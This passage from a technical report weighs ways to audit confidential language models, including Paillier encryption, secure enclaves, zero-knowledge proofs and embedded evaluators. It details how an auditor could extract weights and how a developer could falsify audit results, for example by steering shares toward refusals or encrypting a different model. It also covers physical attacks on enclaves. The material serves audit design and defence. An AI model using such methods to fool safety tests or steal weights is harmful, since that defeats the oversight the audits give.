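Suppose the encrypted weight is 3, the encrypted error signal is −1, the readable activation is 2 and the step size is 1. The auditor can compute an encryption of the updated weight, 3 − (−1 × 2) = 5, because only one factor in the product is encrypted. This works for the embedding table, since the auditor knows which tokens it used. In later layers, the error signal and the activation are both secret, so the auditor needs the developer's help with each product. The auditor also needs help to compute the error signal, because the backward pass includes nonlinear steps.

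The parties can reduce the work by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Ten passes over a 500-token example would then take about 25,000 core-hours for the original model's linear layers. The nonlinear steps add more, and training generally needs greater precision than running a model. Encrypted training is therefore feasible only at small scale, at best. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on 6,000 conversations to plant some of their behaviours, which would be impractical under encryption.

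Fine-tuning is easier if the developer does it without encryption. The auditor reveals one test question with a correct answer, and the developer trains the model on it and then encrypts the new model, which takes about 1,300 core-hours. The auditor can keep its other questions secret. However, it has to trust the developer to train the model properly, and it must reveal a question for each task, because training on one task didn't reliably restore performance on another. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

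### Verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B

All the tests require the two parties to work together on the model's own nonlinear steps. The table lists only the extra help each test needs. In every case, the auditor can be the only one to see the result.

| Test | What Paillier covers beyond running the model | Extra help needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The four answer scores | Developer reveals its shares of the scores | Feasible |
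| Refusals, short answers | The scores for each next token | Comparisons, or all scores revealed | Feasible |
| Dangerous capabilities, long answers | The scores for each next token | Comparisons, or all scores revealed | Small scale |
| Adaptive red-teaming | The scores for each next token | As for long answers, with a wait between turns | Small scale |
| Agent tasks with tools | The scores for each next token | As for long answers, over far more tokens | Impractical, except a few short tasks |
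| Linear probes | The whole probe score | Developer decrypts the blinded score | Feasible |
| Steering | Probe scores used to suppress a direction; adding a vector needs no encryption | Agreement on which changes to allow | Small scale |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen features | The encoder's weighted sums and the decoder | Developer decrypts blinded scores | Feasible |
| Sparse autoencoder, all features | The encoder's weighted sums and the decoder | A secure ReLU for each feature, if scores stay hidden | Small scale |
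| Gradient-based search | The backward pass through linear layers | Slopes at every nonlinear step | Impractical |
| Fine-tuning under encryption | Updates with only one encrypted factor | The rest of the backward pass, and products of two secrets | Small scale at best; impractical with thousands of examples |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Nothing extra, since training is unencrypted | Developer trains honestly and encrypts the new model | Feasible |

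## Protecting the weights and checking that the answers are real

The tests described so far assume that both parties follow the protocol, but each may have a reason not to. An auditor, or an intruder on its computers, could use the tests to copy the model, and a developer could falsify its part of the computation to get a better audit result.

### What honest answers reveal about the weights

Encryption hides the weights during the computation, but the results still depend on them. Piva and colleagues note that a user with enough answers could build an imitation of the model even if a trusted third party ran it and passed on only the answers.

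Linear layers leak the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 of the single-position inputs described earlier would reveal all 16.8 million weights in the matrix that produces a layer's queries. The outputs of linear layers therefore have to stay blinded or split into shares throughout the audit.

The last layer is an exception, because its outputs are the scores from which the model picks the next token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that enough full lists of these scores reveal the width of the layer and also the last matrix up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix (4,096 × 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B).

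Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, to this extent for under $20. They estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's last layer would cost under $2,000. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer holds only about 6.5% of the weights.

Hiding the scores slowed the attack but didn't stop it, because OpenAI's interface let users add a constant to any token's score. An attacker could measure the gap between a token's score and the highest score by raising the token's score until it took the lead. The best version needed 3.7 queries per score. An auditor that holds additive shares could do the same by changing its share of a score.

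### When the auditor breaks the protocol

The auditor can also learn weights directly by changing its shares. Suppose an activation entering the last layer is 10, split into 4 for the auditor and 6 for the developer. If the weight connecting it to the answer "A" is 5, the activation contributes 50 to A's score. If the auditor changes its share from 4 to 5, the contribution rises to 55, and the increase of 5 equals the weight.

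*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated an attack of this general kind on many semi-honest protocols. A client that broke the protocol's rules learned the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only the model's answers, and it could do so for much deeper networks.

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes an attack on protocols that combine homomorphic encryption with other secure computation. The attack can extract each layer separately, so adding layers doesn't protect the model. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, it needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average. At that rate, extracting a language model with eight billion weights would take up to 400 billion queries, so an attacker could more realistically steal part of the model than all of it.

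With encrypted weights, the auditor has an even simpler option. It already holds every weight as a ciphertext, and in some tests, such as linear probes, the developer decrypts a blinded number and sends it back. The auditor could send a blinded weight instead. With the toy key, it takes 683, the encryption of the weight 3, and adds 10 under encryption with a fresh mask to get 744. The developer decrypts this to 13 and returns it, and the auditor subtracts 10 to recover the weight.

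The developer can't tell that anything is wrong, because a blinded weight looks just like a blinded probe score. A 2048-bit plaintext can hold about 250 eight-bit weights. Probing 1,000 conversations of 100 tokens each takes 100,000 decryptions, which could leak 25 million weights, or 0.3% of the model.

*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the same weakness in a system with three parties. A server computes on a company's encrypted model and a client's encrypted data, and the client and the company decrypt the result together. If the server and the client collude, the server can return encrypted weights in place of the result, and the company will help decrypt them.

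The researchers' defence hides a second calculation inside each ciphertext. The company adds its own inputs in secret positions and refuses to help decrypt the output if the results for those inputs are wrong. With 32 such positions in a vector of 1,024, they calculate that a server would have a 72% chance of stealing ten weights unnoticed, but only about a 1% chance of stealing 128.

This defence doesn't transfer easily to a Paillier audit. It requires the model's owner to prepare the inputs, but in a Paillier audit the auditor chooses its own shares and keeps them secret. The defence also can't yet handle some common ways of multiplying matrices.

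### Limiting what the auditor receives

A better defence in an audit is for the developer to stop returning decrypted numbers. Instead, the developer can enter the decrypted number into a garbled circuit, and the auditor can enter its blinding number. The circuit subtracts the blinding number and releases only a rounded score, or only whether the score is above a threshold. If the auditor substitutes a weight for the score, it learns a few bits instead of 2,048.

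The developer can limit the total leak without knowing which attack the auditor might use. If only the results leak, the auditor can't learn more bytes of information about the weights than the results contain. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8 GB at one byte per weight.

| Results released | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| One letter from A to D for each of 1,000 questions | 250 bytes |
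| Four 16-bit scores for each of 1,000 questions | 8 kB |
| 100,000 probe scores, rounded to 16 bits | 200 kB |
| 500,000 generated tokens | 1.1 MB |
| All 128,256 scores, at 16 bits each, for 500,000 tokens | 128 GB |

Only the last row exceeds the size of the model, so the developer should refuse to release full lists of scores. For written answers, this means doing the extra computation to choose each token by encrypted comparison. The limit applies only to copying the weights, so someone could still use 500,000 tokens of answers to train another model to behave similarly.

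Several ordinary defences work badly when the developer can't see the prompts. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how many scores a user can learn for any one prompt, or looking for suspicious patterns of queries, but both require seeing the prompts. Adding noise to the scores, which Joye and Petitcolas also suggest, is weaker too, because an auditor can repeat a prompt 100 times and average the results, making the noise ten times smaller. Rounding is safer because it gives the same result every time.

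Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warns that physical measurements of a processor could reveal weights even while it computes on encrypted data. The developer should consider this risk if it moves its machines into the same data centre as the auditor's to shorten the waiting time.

### What encrypted weights commit the developer to

The auditor's main protection is that the developer can't change the encrypted weights after handing them over. With a properly made key, every Paillier ciphertext has exactly one plaintext, so even the holder of the private key can't decrypt it to anything else. This would hold even against a quantum computer, which might one day be able to decrypt the weights.

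But the developer makes the key, and a badly made key breaks this guarantee. Suppose the developer secretly uses the same prime twice, so that n = 3 × 3 = 9 and n² = 81. The ciphertext 28 then encrypts 3 with r = 1, because 1 + 3 × 9 = 28. It also encrypts 0 with r = 4, because 4⁹ mod 81 = 28. The developer could decide later whether to claim that the ciphertext encrypts 3 or 0.

The auditor can test for this by giving the developer a number y and asking for an n-th root, meaning an x for which x^n mod n = y. Every y that shares no factor with n has such a root if the key is proper, but at most a third do if the key is bad like the one above. A developer with such a bad key therefore has less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of answering all 40 random challenges.

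Neither party should be able to choose the challenges. The remainder of a ciphertext modulo n is r^n mod n, so its n-th root is r. An auditor that could choose the challenges could ask for this root, remove the mask and read the weight. The parties can instead generate the challenges with a public hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable number.

The auditor should publish a hash of the whole encrypted model on the day it arrives, so neither side can later claim the audit used a different file.

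### Swapping in another matrix

The developer also holds the readable weights and uses them on its share of every activation. A dishonest developer could use a different, better-behaved model there. If x is the activation, a is the auditor's share and d is the developer's, then x = a + d. The auditor computes Wa from the encrypted weights, but the developer computes W′d with another matrix W′. The sum is

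Wa + W′(x − a) = W′x + (W − W′)a.

The first term is the other model's clean answer. The second depends on the auditor's random share, which the developer doesn't know and can't subtract. For example, suppose W = 3, W′ = 5 and x = 10, and the auditor's share is 1,000,004. The correct output is 30 and the other model's would be 50, but the parties get 3 × 1,000,004 + 5 × (−999,994) = −1,999,958.

With 32-bit shares, changing one weight by one unit typically shifts an output by hundreds of millions or more, which is larger than any real total in most layers. The argument therefore holds for the linear layers. A developer that has encrypted one model can't use this method to pass off another model's answers as the first one's. This argument applies only when the weights are encrypted, because if the prompts are encrypted instead, the developer can multiply the whole activation by W′ and get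 W′x with no noise.

Noise can still help a dishonest developer. In a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a model that produces nonsense picks the right letter about 25% of the time, so it appears to lack that knowledge. The auditor needs a way to tell whether a low score comes from ignorance or sabotage.

### Changes that leave no noise

The developer can cheat more effectively by steering the model than by swapping matrices. Like the auditor, it can do this by adding a vector to its shares. A vector that makes the model more cautious would change the model's behaviour throughout the test without producing nonsense.

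The last step is even easier to manipulate. Models often begin a refusal with one of a few words, such as "Sorry". Without reading the prompt, the developer can add 5 to its share of that word's score, which makes the word about 150 times as likely relative to every other word.

The developer could also falsify the nonlinear steps. In the earlier example of squaring 5, the developer returned an encryption of 196. If it returned an encryption of 199, the auditor would get 28 instead of 25. With a garbled circuit, the party that builds it could build the wrong one. A dishonest developer could replace ReLU with another function, and a dishonest auditor could build a circuit that reveals the developer's shares.

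Piva and colleagues accept that their protocol can't guarantee correct answers, and expect a service provider to behave honestly to protect its reputation. They also suggest anonymous connections, so that a provider can't single out particular users for false answers. Neither safeguard helps much in an audit, because a failed safety test could damage the developer's reputation more than an undetected lie, and the developer knows who is running the encrypted test.

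### Encrypting the wrong model

The developer could also cheat before the audit begins by encrypting a different model from the one it offers to the public, and the auditor couldn't tell from the ciphertexts.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, found a related gap in cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly. A company can declare a large model and fill its layers with a much smaller one. Some layers pass their inputs through unchanged, and wide layers use only a small part of their width. Every proof is valid because the answers come from the committed weights. The company pays only to run the small model, and the answers are only as good as the small model's.

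An auditor with encrypted weights can't inspect them for such tricks. For a safety test, though, the declared size matters less than whether the public model uses the same weights. If it does, the test results apply to it even if the company has exaggerated its size.

### Checking decryptions and shares

Proving that a decryption is correct takes little computation if the auditor is allowed to see the number. The developer reveals the plaintext and the random number r, and the auditor encrypts the plaintext again with r and checks that the ciphertexts match. To prove that 683 decrypts to 3, the developer reveals 3 and r = 2, and the auditor confirms that 106 × 18 mod 1225 = 683. With a 2048-bit key, this takes the auditor about 12 milliseconds, so checking 4,000 results would take less than a minute.

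The developer can't do this for the linear layers. If it revealed a decrypted output, the auditor would subtract its own blinding number and get Wa. Since the auditor chose a, it could work out W from enough of these outputs. The developer would instead have to prove that it used the hidden number correctly in the next step, which takes more complex protocols.

One method attaches a secret check value, called a tag, to each share. Suppose the developer's share is 6, and the auditor holds two secret numbers, 7 and 20. The developer also holds the tag 7 × 6 + 20 = 62, which the parties computed without revealing the secret numbers. If the developer changes its share to 9, it needs the tag 7 × 9 + 20 = 83, but it can't calculate this without knowing the 7. This prevents the developer from secretly steering the model.

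Lehmkuhl and colleagues use such tags in *Muse*, but they do so to protect the model's owner from a dishonest client. Their protocol was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower during the test than a comparable semi-honest one. Most of the extra work comes before the test, and *SIMC 2.0* (2022) reports that *Muse* needs at least 15 times as much computation and traffic as DELPHI, a similar semi-honest protocol.

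If the same factor applied to Paillier, the linear arithmetic for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost about $750,000 instead of $50,000. This estimate is rough because *Muse* uses different encryption and wasn't designed for language models. It also covers only the developer's protection against the auditor, and the auditor would need similar protection against the developer.

### Using questions with known answers

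*Fusion* (2022) guards against dishonest model owners by having the client mix its own inputs with samples whose correct results it already knows. The owner can't tell them apart, so it risks being caught whenever it cheats. The protocol was about 48 times faster than an existing one with full protection against cheating, and used about 31 times less traffic. Running ResNet50, an image classifier, took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of traffic over a long-distance connection. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also uses private inference to verify results with little overhead, in this case for language models.

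Easy multiple-choice questions give an auditor a good defence against noise. Suppose the auditor hides 20 questions that the model always gets right among its prompts, and the developer adds noise to half of all prompts at random. The model then has a 62.5% chance of answering each easy question correctly, and a less than one in 10,000 chance of answering all 20 correctly.

Subtle steering is harder to catch because it may change the answers to dangerous questions but not to easy ones, so the auditor needs check questions that resemble the real ones. After the encrypted test, the auditor can send some of its secret prompts, chosen at random, to the public model, as in the agreement test for polynomials, but from an account that the developer can't connect to the audit. This also helps detect whether the developer encrypted the wrong model.

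If the developer has changed 5% of the answers, 60 such comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They are much less likely to catch a single changed answer among 1,000. The auditor also has to allow for small rounding differences.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

The strongest evidence would be a zero-knowledge proof, for each answer, that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor can check it without seeing the weights or trusting the developer to follow a protocol.

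These proofs have improved quickly. zkLLM, from 2024, could handle models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, with a 183 kB proof that took 2.4 seconds to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured about 25.5 minutes for 32 layers, using a reworked version of the software and synthetic weights.

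FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), produces proofs for the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), FlashProve hides the weights, produces proofs of about 18.8 MB and processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor.

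At that speed, generating one proof for each of 1,000 answers with FlashProve's full window of 1,024 tokens would take about 2.6 hours. But by default each proof checks only one token, so checking all 500 tokens in every answer would take about 1,300 hours. FlashProve can also check a whole answer at once against a looser standard.

| System | Largest model reported | Time | Weights hidden? | What a proof checks |
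|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes per run | Yes | One run of the model |
| Solberg's *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No | Every generated token |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 111 tokens per second | Yes | One token by default |

Solberg's *Sable* covers the whole answer, including random sampling and the point where the model stops. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

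Checking only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that randomly chosen layers were computed correctly and reports one run on Llama-2-70B. In an audit, this reduces the work less than it seems to, because steering a single layer may be enough to change an answer. A proof covering four of 80 layers would miss a change to one layer 95% of the time.

FlashProve and *Sable* also prove that the answers came from a whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from those of the model that customers use. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. In *Sable*, the difference was 13.7%.

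In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove the computation that the company's servers actually perform. The default settings accept an answer even if almost half of its tokens break the rules, which is far too lenient for a safety test. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main full test used a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds.

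A developer could use such proofs as evidence that the public model is the one that was audited. It would commit to the weights once, save its public answers, and later prove that a random selection of them came from those weights. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to process the same text normally, so proving every public answer would require a lot of computation. If the audit itself used Paillier, the developer would also have to prove that the Paillier ciphertexts and the other commitment contain the same weights, which none of these systems does. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training, which might eventually connect a commitment to a particular training run.

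The developer has to know every activation to construct the proof, so it can't construct one for a prompt that is kept secret from it. After the encrypted test, the auditor could reveal some of its prompts and ask for proofs of the correct answers. If the proven answers differ from the encrypted results by more than rounding can explain, something went wrong in the test.

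## Choosing between Paillier and other ways to test a confidential model

In 2017, Andrew Trask proposed encrypting neural networks' weights. He was later lead author of a 2026 report on a real test in which the developer hid the weights and the auditor hid the prompts. The test used protected hardware instead of homomorphic encryption.

Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Secure hardware and on-site testing can both handle much larger tests than Paillier, but the auditor has to trust the hardware maker or the developer. Paillier is still useful for smaller calculations, mainly sums.

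### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a computing environment whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The processor encrypts that memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The model runs on decrypted numbers, so nonlinear steps cause no difficulty.

Before sending any secrets, each party needs to know what software the enclave is running. The chip maker builds secret numbers into every chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The enclave uses this key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of its software. Each party checks the signature against the maker's certificates and compares the hash with the one it expected. Each party also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

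The hash is informative only if outsiders can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. They can't do this for the chip's firmware, which is secret, so everyone has to trust the chipmaker for that part.

Both parties must also approve the code that will handle their secrets, but the developer's code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each party hide parts of its code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, and none of those functions can send data out.

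### The Gemini pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the test in August 2026. AVERI, an audit organisation, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

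Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange a dummy model and dummy questions to practise on.
4. Both upload their code and secret files over encrypted connections.
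5. Each reviews the other's code, except for the hidden parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, using Intel's memory protection and one Nvidia H100 processor. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

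Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5% to the computation, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and didn't measure the overhead in the pilot. They report no scores or running times.

They also admit several gaps. Gemini depends partly on Google's proprietary code, and replacing that code with open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it called only approved functions, but accepted this and went ahead. Outsiders can't rebuild the exact operating system either, because the build requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

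These gaps weaken protection for the prompts more than for the weights. Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the prompts, but AVERI had to trust that Google's uninspected code didn't leak them and that Google ran its attestation service honestly. The pilot is still a clear improvement on sending prompts to an ordinary server.

An earlier trial in 2024 involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but nothing in it was secret. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data was five rows from a public biology dataset.

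Model size is another limit, because an H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. Larger models need several processors, and Trask and colleagues leave tests across many linked machines for future work.

An enclave could also run linear probes, gradient searches or fine-tuning at close to normal speed if the developer approved the code. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give auditors these measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled channel to limit how much information leaves the enclave. The hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

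### Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, so their costs can be compared directly with the Paillier estimates. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in an enclave on an Amazon server with no graphics processor. To fit the model into memory, they compressed it to four bits per weight.

| Measurement | In the enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
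|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger server. Most of the remaining difference comes from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. The graphics processor was more accurate because it ran the uncompressed model with a different context size.

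Generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost about $29, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, and take one small server just over three days. The Paillier arithmetic alone would cost about $50,000.

The design can also show that the public gets the audited model. After the test, the enclave signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions, then publishes it in a public log. The developer then serves the model from another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Users receive signed evidence that their answers came from the audited model. This requires the developer to run its public service in enclaves, which is a much bigger commitment than a single audit.

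Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. Users can then choose which maker's attestation to believe, which makes the result harder to fake. But the secrets are also easier to steal, because an attacker has to break only one of the enclaves.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are most vulnerable to someone with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, a 2025 attack in which a tampered memory module makes two addresses point to the same memory location. The attacker can use one address to interfere with data that the enclave protects at the other. AMD, whose enclaves were the main target, responded with a firmware update.

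TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, is harder to fix. Researchers placed a probe costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and memory, and extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation for an enclave that doesn't exist. Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to stop this kind of physical attack.

Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't work together against the user. But the cloud company might not need the chip maker's help if it can physically attack the machine. In the Gemini pilot, the cloud company and the developer were both Google. There is no sign that Google tampered with anything, but an auditor with very sensitive prompts should prefer a machine in a neutral data centre. The developer would then have to trust that data centre with its weights.

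*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in enclosures that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them. This would address the problem directly, but the design is for future hardware.

Enclaves have one long-term advantage over encrypted weights. When the test ends, the auditor has no encrypted copy of the model to keep and perhaps decrypt years later.

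### Working inside the developer's offices

A developer can also give outside evaluators supervised access to its systems. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a limited, remote version using PySyft, in which a researcher proposes a question and the model's owner decides whether to approve it. Evaluators embedded at the company can see much more.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

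In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but can't check it themselves.

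METR could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

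Access varies between assessors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the systems that control them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits of their work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week project on OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see the models' raw written reasoning, many past transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment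 from OpenAI and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's programme falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no common standard exists yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

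Embedded evaluators can examine a company's procedures as well as its models. But they usually work on the company's devices, so they have to assume the company could see any test questions they use. They also depend on the company for access.

### Tasks that suit Paillier

Paillier is a good choice when the audit needs only a sum. Suppose three auditors test the same model with their own private questions and find 3, 4 and 2 dangerous answers. They want to publish the total without revealing their separate counts. With the toy key, they encrypt the counts as 683, 1062 and 53. Multiplying these modulo 1225 gives 388, which decrypts to the total, 9.

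The key holder could decrypt each auditor's ciphertext, so it must see only the final one. The auditors can pass a running product from one to the next and send only the last result to the key holder. This requires at least three auditors, because with two, each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. With a real key, this takes a fraction of a second, and one ciphertext can hold 63 totals for different kinds of failure.

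Error rates for different groups of people are also sums. xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, showed this in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025). In the paper, one government agency has a model and knows which of its predictions were right, but doesn't collect demographic data. The Census Bureau has that data. The two agencies want to know the model's accuracy for each group without showing each other their records.

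The demonstration uses Private Join and Compute, a protocol that Google (2019) released for combining two private datasets. It works in three stages:

1. Each party encrypts its list of people's IDs with its own secret key, and then the other party encrypts the list again. The order makes no difference, so the same ID always ends up as the same number. For example, with secret exponents 3 and 7 and a modulus of 23, the ID 5 becomes 14 either way.
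2. The agency attaches an encrypted 1 to each ID if the model's prediction was right, or an encrypted 0 if it was wrong.
3. The Census Bureau finds the IDs that appear in both lists and adds up the attached numbers under encryption. The agency decrypts the total.

If N people appear in both lists and the model was right about K of them, its accuracy for the group is K/N. The parties run the protocol once for each group. In an example from slides by Lazovich, two people match and the model was right about one, so the accuracy is 50%.

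The matching stage uses a different kind of encryption, but Paillier can do the addition, and Google's open-source code uses it for that. xD's demonstration may not use Paillier. *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025) says the team used another library, Private-ID, but doesn't name the encryption scheme. The demonstration used only public data.

In a fairness audit of a small employment model, Walton compared Private Join and Compute with differential privacy, which protects people by adding random noise. Private Join and Compute gave exact results, while the noise made the differential privacy results less certain. But exact totals can reveal one person's result if the agency learns the total for a group and then for the same group without that person. The parties should agree on a minimum group size and refuse requests for groups that differ by only a few people.

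Paillier also works for small linear classifiers. Suppose a lender's secret scoring formula is a weighted sum of 50 facts about each applicant, and an auditor has 100,000 applicants' records that it can't share. Based on the timings in earlier sections, computing and decrypting one blinded score takes about 16 milliseconds, so the whole test takes less than half an hour on one core.

The main danger is leakage, since 50 exact scores are usually enough to work out all 50 weights. If the auditor only wants to compare the average scores of two groups, it can average each group's facts and compute one score per group from those averages, so the lender reveals two numbers instead of 100,000. Approval rates are harder because each score has to be compared with a threshold. A garbled circuit could do this with about 6 GB of traffic at MiniONN's rate, which is manageable.

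### Comparing the methods

The costs below are for 500,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, the equivalent of 1,000 answers of 500 tokens.

| Method | Whom the parties have to trust | Cost | Model size | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The developer, with the prompts and the results | Under $1 | Any | Written answers, sometimes with scores |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, to give honest access; the evaluators, to keep secrets | Mainly staff time | Any | Potentially all, including reviews of training and procedures |
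| Secure enclave | The chip maker and whoever houses the machine | $29 without a graphics processor, probably much less with one | Limited to one processor in the pilot | Any that the developer approves |
| Paillier, encrypted weights | Each other, to follow the protocol | Over $50,000, plus nonlinear steps | No full language model yet | Mainly short answers and probes |
| Fully homomorphic encryption, encrypted prompts | The developer, to compute honestly | About $86,000 | About 8 billion weights | Mainly short answers |

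### How to choose

An auditor can choose a method by answering these questions in order:

1. **Is the audit about the model or the company?** If the answer depends on how the company trains, monitors or uses its models, the auditor needs embedded access.
2. **What has to stay secret, and from whom?** If only the weights are secret, the ordinary interface is enough for written answers, and embedded evaluators can do tests that need activations. If the auditor suspects false answers, it can ask for zero-knowledge proofs, since the developer may see these prompts.
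3. **Is the result a sum or the output of a small linear model?** If so, Paillier can produce it cheaply without special hardware.
4. **Do both sides trust the same hardware maker?** If the prompts have to stay secret from the developer, an enclave is usually the best choice. The auditor should also ask who can physically reach the machine, who verifies the attestation and how much of the code it can inspect.
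5. **How many tokens does the test need?** If no hardware is acceptable, the parties have to rely on encryption. Multiple-choice questions are then affordable, but long answers are expensive even on a small model, and large agent tests are impractical.

For example, a government institute with 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons would probably choose an enclave in a data centre that both it and the developer accept. If the institute trusted no chip maker, it could use multiple-choice questions and encrypt the prompts with a fully homomorphic scheme. It would then need another way to check that the developer had used the right model.

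Encrypting a whole language model with Paillier makes sense only in unusual cases. The auditor would need the developer to commit to the weights in advance, both sides would have to reject enclaves, and the test would have to be short. Even then, a lattice scheme would be much faster. The parties would have reason to prefer Paillier only if they thought lattice problems were more likely to be broken than factoring.
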